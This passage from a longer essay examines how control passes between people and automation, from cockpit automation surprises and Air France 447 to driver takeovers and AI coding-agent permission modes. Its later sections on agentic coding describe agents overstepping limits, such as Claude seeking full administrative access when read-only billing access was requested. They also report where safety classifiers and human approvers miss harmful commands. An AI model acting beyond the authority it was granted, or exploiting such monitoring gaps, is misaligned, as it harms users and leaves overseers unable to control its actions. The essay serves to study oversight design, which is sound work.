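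Later, the researchers simulated the loss of the radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway. The main sign was that some indications disappeared from the display. Some pilots looking directly at the display took several minutes to notice. When asked how they would leave the automatic approach mode to avoid other traffic, seven pilots knew none of the three methods and only three pilots knew them all.

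Experience helped with some tasks. Five of the six trainees, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots, forgot at least once to activate the mode needed to reach a new target they had entered. But pilots did not reliably discover the gaps in their knowledge through experience. Some said afterwards that they had been unaware of a gap because the relevant situation had never come up.

The study shows that competence in routine work is poor evidence of understanding. Its figures don't measure how often real take-offs go wrong, because Sarter and Woods chose events likely to expose gaps in understanding, and the pilots described the abandoned take-off without having to carry it out.

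Three of the pilots who omitted the autothrottles could explain the system once the researchers asked about it. Sarter and Woods call this inert knowledge, which a person can recite but does not use when it is needed. Inert knowledge makes Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition harder to apply. The three pilots had learned the relevant facts, so in that sense they were in a position to understand the automation. But they would not have had those facts in mind when abandoning a take-off, so a training certificate alone can't show whether they met the condition.

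*Team play with a powerful and independent agent* (Sarter and Woods, 2000) reports a full-mission simulation study, which reproduced a whole flight, of the A320. This aircraft has more independent automation than the 737-300. Mode errors and surprises still occurred despite the more capable automation. Pilots also seemed to have more opportunities to intervene late or not at all, which the researchers tentatively attribute to the systems acting more independently and depending more on one another.

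Automation surprises seem to be fairly common in ordinary flying, though most are harmless. *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017) reports a survey of 200 airline pilots, mostly recruited in the Netherlands, and estimates that each pilot has about three a year. In 90% of cases the surprise did not put the aircraft into an undesired state, and only one case led to damage. Respondents said they discovered 89% of the surprises themselves, but pilots can't report surprises they never noticed.

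The survey also asked what had caused the most recent surprise. Pilots blamed a system malfunction in 63% of cases. The researchers interpret most of these answers as misunderstandings of systems that were working properly, because aviation systems are so reliable. They may well be right, but the survey did not check what had happened on any of the flights. Pilots said that only 12% of cases involved too much trust in the automation, but people may have trouble recognizing their own overconfidence.

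### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, leaving two copilots at the controls. At 02:10 UTC the aircraft's airspeed readings became inconsistent, probably because ice crystals had blocked the sensors. The autopilot and automatic thrust control disconnected, and the copilots suddenly had to fly by hand at about 35,000 feet.

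The aircraft's protections changed at the same time. An A330's flight computers interpret the pilot's stick movements according to a set of rules called a control law. Under normal law, they prevent the pilot from raising the nose so far that the wings stall, or lose much of their lift. When the airspeed readings disagreed, the computers switched to an alternate law without that protection. The copilots therefore became responsible for preventing a stall as well as flying the aircraft. A pull on the stick that would have been safe a minute earlier could now stall the aircraft.

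BEA's *Final Report* (2012), from the French accident investigators, describes cockpit messages showing that the autopilot was off, alternate law applied and protections were lost. No message clearly showed that the airspeed readings disagreed. The copilots realised they had lost reliable speeds, and one read out the message about alternate law. The pilot flying nevertheless pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, slowed and stalled.

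The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. It later stopped while the aircraft was still stalled, because the measured speed had fallen so low that the computers rejected the data the warning depended on. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the data became valid and the warning started again. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft hit the sea less than three minutes later.

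BEA concluded that the accident followed from the inconsistent airspeed readings, the autopilot disconnection and change of flight control law, and "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path", as quoted in AINonline's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012). Neither copilot called for the procedure for unreliable airspeed. AVweb adds that neither had training in flying by hand at high altitude. BEA also listed possible reasons why the crew did not respond to the stall warning, including the difficulty of understanding what alternate law meant for stall protection and some display guidance that may have made the pilot's inputs seem correct.

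One copilot read the name of the new control law aloud, so missed information does not fully explain the crash. The crew probably lacked a working understanding of what the new law meant, and they were also dealing with warnings and unreliable readings. Investigators can only infer what the copilots believed, and surprise or fear may explain the first pull on the stick better than any theory about control laws. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings at cruising altitude and landed safely. The copilots had authority over the aircraft from the moment the autopilot disconnected, and recovery was physically possible for some time. It is much less clear whether they had control, if control includes having the information needed to use it. Elish uses the crash as an example of a moral crumple zone.

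### The out-of-the-loop problem

A person may also lose track of a task by not doing it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial its human operator's contribution becomes. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) explains her argument that supervisors need skill to know what to look for when checking whether automation is working correctly, and to be useful if they have to take over. But automation removes much of the practice that keeps people skilled. Researchers use the term "out-of-the-loop problem" for the resulting difficulty in taking over.

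Endsley and Kiris tested one explanation in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants made decisions about a car journey. Some decided alone. For others, a computerised adviser made recommendations, acted with the participant's consent, acted unless the participant vetoed its choice, or acted by itself. The adviser then failed, and everyone had to decide without it.

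After the automation failed, people who had worked under full automation took longer to make decisions than people who had worked by hand. They also understood the situation less well, though their knowledge of the basic facts was not clearly worse. Intermediate levels of automation generally did less harm. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from actively working through a problem to passively watching the automation solve it.

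If this is right, giving a supervisor more information may not be enough, because the supervisor can take in the facts without working out what they mean. A simple laboratory task can't show how large the effect would be for a pilot or engineer with years of practice, but it does suggest that an approval step keeps people involved only to the extent that they think about the decision.

### Automation has also made flying safer

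The overall safety record favors automation, despite the crashes and surprises. Olson credits automated cockpit systems with a large part in making flying safe, precise and economical. By 2001 there were fewer than two accidents per million departures, and the rate had fallen dramatically over 30 years. Automation reduces errors caused by fatigue, and it can land an aircraft in conditions too poor for a pilot to land by hand. A fair assessment has to count the accidents it prevents, even though there are no investigations of them.

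The accident rate can't isolate the effect of automation, since aircraft, training and air traffic control were changing too. Olson also notes that the rate improved little in the 15 years before 2001, despite further advances in automation. Still, it would be odd to respond to Bangalore or Air France 447 by asking pilots to fly every long trip by hand. Woods and Sarter treat the surprises as failures of coordination between people and automation, rather than blaming either human error or too much automation. That seems right, and it means a system can be safer on average while leaving its operator badly placed to prevent the accidents that remain. The average supports the decision to automate, but it doesn't show that a particular operator had a fair chance to prevent a particular crash.

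### Do the findings apply to software agents?

Woods and Sarter find that automation is most likely to surprise its users when it acts without an immediate instruction, they have gaps in their understanding of it, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. A coding agent in automatic mode meets the first condition and can easily meet the other two. Its user may also have given an instruction an hour earlier that no longer fits the work, like the crew with the outdated cruising altitude.

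Software updates can add to the confusion. During the 737 survey, the airline was using three slightly different versions of the flight management software. Pilots made 54 reports about entering data, mostly because an entry that worked in one version did not work in another. A developer who moves between coding tools, or whose tool changes its permission rules in an update, could similarly misremember the rules. The stakes would be higher because an agent might act when the developer expects it to ask.

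Pilots can also learn more precisely than developers how their automation will behave. Mauro and colleagues recommend teaching pilots what each mode controls, what data it uses, what targets it pursues and what it does when it reaches or misses them. A vendor can document an agent's permission modes this way, but it can't specify exactly how a language model will pursue a goal within them. Better training could therefore correct a developer's mistaken beliefs about an agent's permissions, but the developer would still be quite uncertain about how the agent will act.

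Other differences favour developers. They can often stop an agent and read what it has done, whereas pilots can't pause an aircraft in mid-air. Version control also lets developers undo many changes to code. These protections are weaker when an agent can delete data, send messages or change a running service. But airlines train pilots, test them regularly and normally put two in the cockpit, while a developer may supervise several agents alone with no training in their modes.

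Direct evidence about developers is much thinner. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 tasks by 16 experienced developers. The developers took 19% longer when they could use the tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. So experienced developers can be wrong about whether a tool speeds them up or slows them down. But the study measured beliefs about speed, not about what an agent had done or was allowed to do, and current agents are far more capable than the tools it tested.

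The simulator method would transfer well to studying developers who work with AI agents. Researchers could give developers a realistic task, have the tool change its permission mode partway through, and then pause the work to ask what the agent had already changed and what it could do next without asking. Comparing the answers with the log would reveal poor mode awareness, and asking the developers to explain the rules would reveal faulty mental models. Aviation research gives good reasons to expect both problems, but it can't show how often developers are wrong when they believe an agent will ask first.

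## How a person takes control back

Someone who has lost track of what automation is doing may have to catch up just as it hands the task back. Researchers have studied this most closely in cars, where a driver may have only seconds to take over. The process starts with a transition demand, the car's signal that the driver must take control. The driver notices the signal, looks up, works out what is happening on the road, acts, and eventually gets the car under stable control.

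The steps don't always come in that order, since a startled driver can grab the wheel before looking at the road. This matters for responsibility because sensors can easily detect a hand on the wheel but not the moment when the driver understands the situation, so a log could show the driver in charge during several seconds when they had authority over the car but little control.

### From first response to stable control

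Takeover time usually means the time between a demand to take over and the driver's first deliberate action, such as steering, braking or switching the system off. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. Averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds.

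Drivers took longer to take back control if they were holding a device such as a phone, or doing something else that kept their eyes off the road. They also took longer if the request to take over was only visual, with no sound or vibration, and if they had not already taken over once in the same experiment. They responded faster when the situation was urgent.

Urgency makes the average takeover time hard to interpret. A driver three seconds from a stopped lorry has to act within three seconds or hit it, so a fast response may only show that there was little time. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) reports a simulator study without this urgency, in which 26 drivers took over when they felt ready. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. The paper recommends that designers plan for this whole range instead of the average, which seems right, because a car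 that allowed everyone the average time would rush the drivers who need the most time.

Even a deliberate first action doesn't show that the driver has taken in the situation. *Transitioning to Manual Driving Requires Additional Time after Automation Deactivation* (Vogelpohl, Kühn and colleagues, 2018) reports that 90% of heavily distracted drivers had switched the automation off within seven to eight seconds, but it took 12 to 15 seconds for 90% to have looked at a mirror and the speedometer. So some drove by hand for several seconds before checking their speed or the traffic behind them.

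Drivers take even longer to steer steadily again. In the simulator study *Transition to Manual* (Merat et al., 2014), drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise the car's position in its lane. They did better when the automation switched off at regular intervals than when it switched off because they had been looking away from the road.

Simulators make these measurements possible, but they also limit what the measurements show about real driving. Participants usually know they will be tested, and they can't be hurt, so a driver on a real motorway might be slower to notice a demand to take over and much quicker to act on it. The 40 seconds of unsteady steering were also not necessarily dangerous throughout.

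Depending on the measure, a driver might be "back in control" after three, 12 or 40 seconds. Which time matters for responsibility probably depends on what goes wrong. It may be fair to expect a driver who took the wheel two seconds ago to brake for a lorry directly ahead, but it is much less fair to expect them to know about a motorcycle coming up from behind.

### The transition demand and the fallback manoeuvre

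The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h without further input from the driver. Drivers may use them only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The regulation sets out what the car must do when it needs the driver back:

| Time after the demand starts | What the car does |
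|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Gives a visual signal plus a sound or vibration, suspends entertainment on its own displays, and keeps driving |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Steps up the warning and adds vibration |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | If the driver has not taken over, starts a stopping manoeuvre and turns on the hazard lights |
| Standstill | Switches the system off and stays put until somebody moves the car manually |

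The regulation calls the stopping manoeuvre a minimum risk manoeuvre. The car should normally brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared, and the driver can still take over while it slows down. Systems that operate above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre, so the car can stop on a hard shoulder if that is safer. After a severe failure, the car may start the manoeuvre immediately. China's mandatory standard of July 2026 includes a similar manoeuvre for Level 3 cars, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations.

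A car that kept its speed of 130 km/h for the full ten seconds would cover about 360 metres. Braking at the normal limit would take another nine seconds and 160 metres, so if the driver never responded, the car would stop at least 19 seconds and half a kilometre after the demand began. When the end of automated driving can be predicted, for example at a motorway exit, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before that point, even without a response from the driver. For an unforeseeable event, such as a load falling from a truck, the demand must come as soon as the system detects it.

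The system has to keep driving in the meantime, so the task has not yet passed to a driver who is still looking up. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also legally protects the driver during this interval. The arrangement is safer than an agent's five-minute time-out in one important respect, because the car stops when nobody answers instead of carrying on with its own best guess.

However, the ten seconds are the minimum time the car must wait, and the driver can take over sooner. A driver who takes the wheel and steers after three seconds ends the demand then. If the results of Vogelpohl and colleagues apply, that driver may not look in a mirror for some time.

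### Checking that the driver is ready

A transition demand is of little use if the driver is asleep or in the back seat, so the United Nations regulation requires the car to check on the driver continuously while the system is on. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt, the car starts a transition demand. The car must also treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two separate signs of availability, such as blinking and a conscious head movement, in the last 30 seconds. If it finds the driver unavailable, it gives a warning, and if the driver does nothing for 15 seconds, it starts a transition demand.

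The regulation also sets conditions for ending a demand. A driver who takes hold of the steering wheel, without steering or using the pedals, gets control only if the system confirms that the driver is attentive. The driver counts as attentive if they are looking mainly at the road ahead, looking at the mirrors, or turning their head mainly towards the driving task. This is a sensible guard against accidental touches of the wheel, but it tests where the driver is looking, so a driver can pass it by glancing in a mirror before working out what the cars behind are doing.

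In June 2026 a UN forum adopted broader rules for automated driving, which UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous systems. The rules cover both cars that need a fallback user, who must resume driving when the system requests it, and cars that don't. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, the system must verify that the fallback user is ready before it transfers control. If the user doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a safe state. The rules also require a data recorder.

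It is hard to define when a person is ready to take control. The draft required the system to continuously assess whether the fallback user was "awake" and "correctly seated". In February 2026 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, complained that the draft did not define either term clearly enough. The group supported the principle but said that driver-monitoring cameras work less well in some lighting and with some eyewear. It has an interest in rules that are easy to meet, but the objection seems fair. The two requirements are also weak, because a driver can meet both while absorbed in a film.

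Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council have since proposed stricter tests. GlobalAutoRegs summarises their proposals from September and October 2026, none of which is yet part of the rules. Under one, a user would count as "suitably engaged" only after responding appropriately to the transfer, as well as being in a position to work the controls and looking at the areas that matter for driving. Under another, the system would gradually reduce its steering and braking as the driver took over, and increase them again if the car was becoming unsafe. If the driver was still not suitably engaged when the time ran out, the car would end the handover, go to a safe state and tell the driver why.

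A gradual transfer fits the evidence on steering better than a sudden one, because the driver gets some help while settling down. But the moment when control changes hands is harder to identify, since the driver and the system are both moving the car for a short time. The proposals deal with this by requiring the system to maintain safe control until the procedure is complete. They would also specify that an early notice to get ready doesn't start the procedure. Their sponsors argue that the adopted text doesn't clearly define when the procedure begins, which an investigator would also need to know.

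### Confirming who has control

Pilots use a much older method that needs no sensors. The US Federal Aviation Administration teaches a three-step exchange in its *Airplane Flying Handbook*. The pilot giving up control says "You have the flight controls," the other pilot answers "I have the flight controls," and the first pilot repeats "You have the flight controls." They should also check visually that the other person has the controls.

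The first step is only an offer, so the pilot who makes it keeps flying until the other pilot accepts by replying. The first pilot uses the repetition to confirm hearing the reply, so both pilots know who is flying.

Air France 447 shows what can happen without the exchange. According to the BEA's report, about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, the copilot who was not flying announced a change of controls and took sidestick priority. The other copilot took priority back almost immediately, without announcing it. The two sidesticks on an A330 don't move together, so neither copilot could feel what the other was doing. The aircraft was already stalled, and a proper exchange might not have saved it, but it would have settled which copilot was flying.

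The exchange is better evidence that a person has accepted control than that they can exercise it. A pilot can say the right words and still be wrong about which mode the autopilot is in.

Drivers of partly automated cars can take control without meaning to. Perry and Ammari (2026), in *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, interviewed 16 US drivers who had owned such a car for at least six months. One Tesla driver said he rested an elbow on the armrest to keep steady pressure on the steering wheel, which the car needs to detect that the driver is there. If he flinched, he gripped the wheel harder and control passed to him. He also tapped the brake by reflex on corners, which switched the system off. He thought most of his takeovers were accidental. Another driver said that barely touching the brake pedal was enough to take control.

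Force on the steering wheel has two meanings in this case. A little force signals that the driver is present, and more force signals that the driver wants control. A flinch produces the second signal even though the driver doesn't intend to take control. Pilots, by contrast, claim control by saying "I have the flight controls."

Drivers also described the car abruptly giving control back at difficult points in the road. One said it would "just be like, nope, your turn" when construction work had removed the lane markings. The driver who flinched said the system could also switch itself off at a sharp bend on a country road, where an inattentive driver might go off the edge.

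The interviews can't show how often any of this happens. Perry and Ammari recruited their 16 participants partly through social media and at charging stations, and 12 of them drove Teslas. The cars also seem to have been mostly or entirely Level 2, which requires the driver to watch the road throughout. An accidental takeover in such a car changes who is steering but not who must monitor the road. At Level 3, the system has that duty, so an accidental takeover could also transfer it to the driver.

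Regulation 157 has several protections against this. A driver's turn of the wheel must exceed a minimum force and duration to override the system, and the threshold must depend on whether the driver is attentive. The off switch needs something like a double press, and the car must make sure the driver is in control of the steering when it is used. If a driver brakes hard enough to override the system but isn't holding the wheel, the system issues a transition demand instead of switching off immediately. After any switch-off, the car can't switch automatically to a lesser mode that keeps steering or controlling the speed, because that would leave the driver unsure how much of the driving they had to do. Dana's coding tool had no such rule, and her approval changed its mode without her knowledge.

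### When there is no time to accept

These cases suggest that a transfer is complete only when the receiver is able to act and has accepted control. The pilots' exchange ensures that the receiver has accepted, while the UN readiness checks mainly try to ensure that the receiver is able to act. The driver who flinched may have been able to drive but had not accepted control. Lee, in the invented example, had accepted the session by 14:50 but did not know what mode the agent was in, so by this test the transfer was still incomplete when the agent overwrote the backup.

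Emergencies sometimes leave enough time for an explicit handover. When birds disabled both engines of US Airways Flight 1549 in January 2009, the first officer was flying. About 12 seconds later the captain said "my aircraft" and the first officer replied "your aircraft", which took roughly a second. The exchange could be that short because the captain had been following the flight and already knew what had happened. Someone who hadn't been paying attention would have needed longer to be ready to fly.

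Under the United Nations regulation for lane-keeping systems, the system doesn't hand over control when a collision is seconds away. It must instead carry out an emergency manoeuvre, by braking as hard as necessary or possibly by swerving. It may delay switching off until the danger has passed, and it may reduce or ignore a driver's input that would cause an imminent collision. According to the regulation's introduction, the driver can override the system "at any time", which is hard to reconcile with these exceptions. The exceptions seem justified, since a driver who grabs the wheel half a second before impact is unlikely to help. But if the car ignores the driver's input, the driver shouldn't be held responsible for the steering.

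The principle also needs an exception for people who take control without being offered it. A flying instructor who sees a student about to stall near the ground should take the controls at once and announce it. The instructor is able to act and accepts by acting, so the transfer satisfies the principle. The student doesn't have to agree but must know about the transfer, because otherwise both may pull on the controls.

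The hardest cases are those where the automation stops and the task falls to whoever is there. When the autopilot disconnected on Air France 447, the copilots could not decline control or stop the aircraft while they worked out what was wrong. They had accepted in advance that taking over was part of a pilot's job, so they had a duty to try from the first second, but accepting that duty did not make them more able to carry it out. In such a case the principle can't determine who has to act. It can still limit how much the person who acted should answer for, at least until that person had a realistic chance to understand what was happening.

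Making drivers responsible for driving only once they accept control also carries a risk, because they might do better by ignoring the demand to take over and letting the car stop. The regulation allows the car to stop in its own lane if it can't reach anywhere safer, and a stationary car on a motorway can cause a crash. Separating the duty to drive from the duty to respond avoids this problem. A fallback user who switches the system on has agreed to be available, and can be held responsible for ignoring a clear demand without also being responsible for how the car drove in the meantime. The regulation also discourages ignoring demands by preventing the driver from using the system again after a stopping manoeuvre until they have restarted the car.

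## Where control changes hands in agentic coding

Someone working with a coding agent may have to answer dozens of approval requests in a day. The main risk is that they stop reading the requests, and the log fills up with approvals that nobody thought about. They can usually take as long as they like to answer, unlike a driver taking control back from an automated car, who may do so once or twice on a journey and usually has little time.

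### From assignment to deployment

Suppose Dana, the engineer in the invented example, asks an agent to add discount codes to an online shop. Control or authority may change hands at nine points before customers can use them:

| Step | What changes hands |
|---|---|
| Assignment | Dana gives the agent a goal and lets it explore the code. |
| Plan approval | The agent proposes a plan, and Dana lets it start changing files. |
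| Permission prompt | The agent asks to run one command, and Dana decides. |
| Automatic mode | Dana stops deciding about individual actions. |
| Delegation | The agent gives the testing to a subagent, a second agent that it starts for part of the job. |
| Return | The agent finishes or gets stuck, and Dana decides what happens next. |
| Code review | Dana submits a pull request, a proposal to change the shared code, and a colleague examines it. |
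| Merge | The change becomes part of the code that everyone else builds on. |
| Deployment | The new version goes live, and Lee, who is on call, has to look after it. |

Dana hands over most of the detailed choices at the start. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzes about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A model attributed each meaningful decision in the sessions to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each instruction led to about ten actions, and sometimes more than 100. These figures depend on what the model counted as a meaningful decision, but they suggest that the person who answers for a finished change has usually made few of the choices about how it works.

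A user can also approve a step and hand over control of later ones in a single answer. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the documentation for these settings, a user who likes a plan can either start the work in automatic mode or approve each edit individually. A prompt to run a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) can include an option to approve the command and switch to automatic mode, after which the user is no longer asked about most steps.

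A user can also approve a plan by accident. The key combination that normally switches between modes approves the plan if the user presses it while the plan is awaiting approval. A user who only meant to leave planning would then start the work unintentionally, much as the driver who flinched took over the steering.

### How automatic mode divides the decisions

In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent needs the user's approval for most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. In auto mode, a second model, called a classifier, reviews actions in the user's place and either allows or blocks them.

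Auto mode went from an option to the default within a few months. It launched as a research preview that users had to turn on (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced it as the starting mode for new sessions on individual and team plans from 14 August. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) confirms that by November 2026 it was the starting mode on every plan for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Manual mode is still the default for scripted runs with no user present and for organisations using the configuration for US health-privacy law. Users and administrators can choose a different default.

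Making automatic mode the default weakens the user's acceptance of the arrangement, because users no longer have to decide to turn it on and may have seen only a notice at the top of their first session.

Once the mode is on, Claude Code applies fixed rules first. Users and administrators can list actions to allow, deny or ask about every time. If no rule applies, Claude Code approves actions that only read information and edits to files in the project folder, apart from certain protected files. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands and network requests. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and usually tries another approach.

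The user therefore decides in only a few situations, such as when a rule requires a prompt or when the agent first tries to read a file outside the project folder. Claude Code also suspends any "allow" rule that permits almost any command, because such a rule would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that it doesn't receive the agent's own commentary, because that commentary could lead it to a bad decision. In one case at Anthropic, an employee asked for read-only access to billing information, Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control, and the classifier detected the mismatch.

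The user's messages can also change the classifier's decisions. If Dana writes "don't push", the classifier should block attempts to send code to the shared repository until she says otherwise. But her instruction is not a permanent rule and can be lost when the tool condenses a long conversation. To approve something the classifier has blocked, she has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. Her approval normally covers only that action. By this standard, her approval of a table deletion in the earlier example would not have covered overwriting the backup.

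### When the user gets control back

If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, automatic mode pauses and permission prompts return. When the user approves the action in the prompt, automatic mode resumes. So the invented example, in which Dana's approval restored automatic mode, is close to how Claude Code works. Claude Code shows the active mode in a status bar, but a user concentrating on the command could easily miss it.

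It would be clearer to ask separately whether to resume automatic mode. That would take one more key press, but the user would know that later actions might go ahead without another prompt.

Users can't change the two limits. If the classifier fails to return a verdict, Claude Code blocks the action. In a scripted run with nobody to ask, the action doesn't go ahead either, and the agent continues with what it can still do. By contrast, the early version of Friday in Electric Elves acted alone after five minutes without a reply.

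Automatic mode also encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarification, though Claude still asks when the user's instructions depend on it. A user who wanted fewer permission prompts may therefore also get fewer questions about what they meant. Gulati and colleagues' results suggest that this could be harmful if the agent is missing part of its goal, because an answer that arrives late in the task may no longer help.

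### How the classifier checks delegation

When an agent delegates work, its instructions take the place of a user's message in the subagent's session, so the whole task looks authorised. Suppose Dana asks an agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on the same code), and the agent tells a subagent to delete every remote branch whose name matches a pattern. The subagent has a clear order, but Dana may have meant only the branches on her own computer.

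The classifier therefore checks the task before the subagent starts, while it can still compare the task with what the user wrote, and can refuse the delegation. It then checks each of the subagent's actions by the same rules it applies to the first agent. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews its work and its report. If it finds a problem at that point, the first agent still receives the report, with a warning attached.

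Subagents also inherit automatic mode from the agent that starts them, and Anthropic has them inherit a mode that bypasses nearly all checks in the same way. A user who turns off these checks for one agent therefore turns them off for its subagents too, possibly without knowing that it will start any.

No person takes part in this handover. A subagent can take on a task, but nobody can hold it accountable afterwards, so Dana or her employer remains responsible for making sure the work goes well. The classifier's first check makes it more likely that the subagent is doing something she asked for.

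### Review, merge and deployment

The default rules keep people involved in some later handovers. The classifier should block Claude from merging a pull request that no human has approved, approving its own pull request, turning off automated tests or deploying to a live service.

When Anthropic first described the mode, the classifier blocked Claude from pushing code directly to the main branch. However, by November 2026 the defaults allowed this in the repository Claude was working in. An engineer who learned the original rule could wrongly expect a colleague to review a change before it reached the shared code.

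The service that hosts the code can close this route by blocking direct changes to the main branch. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, after which a rejected change can still go ahead, from an effective gate, where a rejection stops the change. Only an effective gate gives a reviewer control. At a company that deploys automatically after each merge, the reviewer's approval may be the last human decision before the change affects customers.

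### How OpenAI's Codex compares

In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the sandbox mode limits the agent's control, and a separate setting, the approval policy, limits its authority. OpenAI describes the sandbox mode as what Codex can technically do, such as where it can write files and whether it can use the network. The approval policy determines when Codex must ask for approval.

Under one common policy, Codex works freely inside the sandbox and asks before going outside it, while under another it never asks. In May 2026, approval requests went to the user by default, but OpenAI's Auto-review feature let users send them to a reviewer agent instead. This reviewer doesn't check routine actions that the sandbox already allows, whereas Claude Code's classifier checks most shell commands, even those that affect only the project.

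OpenAI keeps the two agents separate because the working agent's job is to finish the task, which it says creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. OpenAI's own configuration, described in *Running Codex safely*, turns on Auto-review and requires the sandbox.

A sandbox makes it easier to say what a user has agreed to, because its limits hold whether or not anyone judges a command correctly. It does less to prevent damage within those limits, such as losing a day's unsaved work. A classifier can take into account what the user wanted, but it can also get that wrong. Claude Code also has an optional sandbox, so a cautious team can use both.

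### How carefully people approve

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of its plans, according to Anthropic. The high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most commands are harmless and somebody who read every one might also approve 97%. Users may also reject a plan because they want a revision. But the gap makes sense if people pay more attention to a plan, which is about what they want, than to a technical command in the middle of the job.

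Many users had already stopped approving each action. In June 2026, half of terminal users had created a standing rule to allow certain shell commands without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that bypasses nearly all checks.

Anthropic tested people's attention more directly with 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research vendor. During each tester's coding session in a test environment, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

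The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, and the classifier caught 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate didn't change with session length.

The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 89.6% of commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone, so a tired person as a second check would have added little.

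The test environment is the main reason for caution. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something. Some may have approved a dangerous command because they assumed, correctly, that nothing there mattered. They also knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what. An engineer with a real customer database might read commands more carefully.

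The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to interpret. Anthropic doesn't report whether it chose the timing of the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, people who reached 50 prompts may have been fast clickers from the beginning, and fatigue would explain less of the drop. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it used to justify the new default. But the difference between 13.6% and 89% is so large that the classifier would probably still do much better than hurried users in a more realistic study. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that automatic mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

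Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% included a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the sessions in automatic mode. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own modes and may have used them for different work.

### What the classifier misses

The classifier did less well in an earlier test on real behaviour. Anthropic collected 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the classifier let 17% of them through. With so few cases, the true rate could easily have been 10% or 30%. Anthropic has changed the classifier since.

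In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but interpreted the user's consent too broadly. For example, it took a request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the code's shared history, which the user hadn't mentioned. In other cases, it took the user's earlier approval of something similar as permission.

Anthropic could have made the classifier stricter. It runs a quick filter, then a slower check of whatever the filter flags. The filter alone missed 6.6% of overreaching actions and blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the slower check cut blocked ordinary actions to 0.4% but raised missed overreaching ones to 17%. Someone at Anthropic had to decide how many more ordinary actions to block in order to catch more overreaching ones.

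Anthropic acknowledges that automatic mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. The later study is consistent with this because it compared the classifier with what people typically do.

Even careful approvers may also lack the information they need. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that cleans up a project and rebuilds it. The command deletes only temporary files in one project, but in another, a build file makes it delete the source code and its history. An approver who sees only the command can't tell which will happen.

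Wu and colleagues created 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command destroyed or overwrote a file, and paired each with a harmless version that used the same command. With Claude Code's automatic mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. The researchers then replaced its classifier with a system that runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and reports the effects to a model, which decides whether to keep them. The harm rate fell to 6.9%, and the system blocked only 2% of the harmless versions. The classifier and its replacement used the same underlying model, so most of the improvement seems to come from better information about each command's effects.

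These tasks were designed to hide the harm, so the 62.7% figure can't be applied to ordinary use. A trial run also can't undo effects outside the copy, such as a message already sent. But the experiment is relevant to how much responsibility an approver should bear, because someone who approves a command with no practical way to learn what it will do has very little control over the result.

### Experienced users interrupt more

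People supervise agents by interrupting them as well as by approving their actions. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* examined how use of Claude Code changed with experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.
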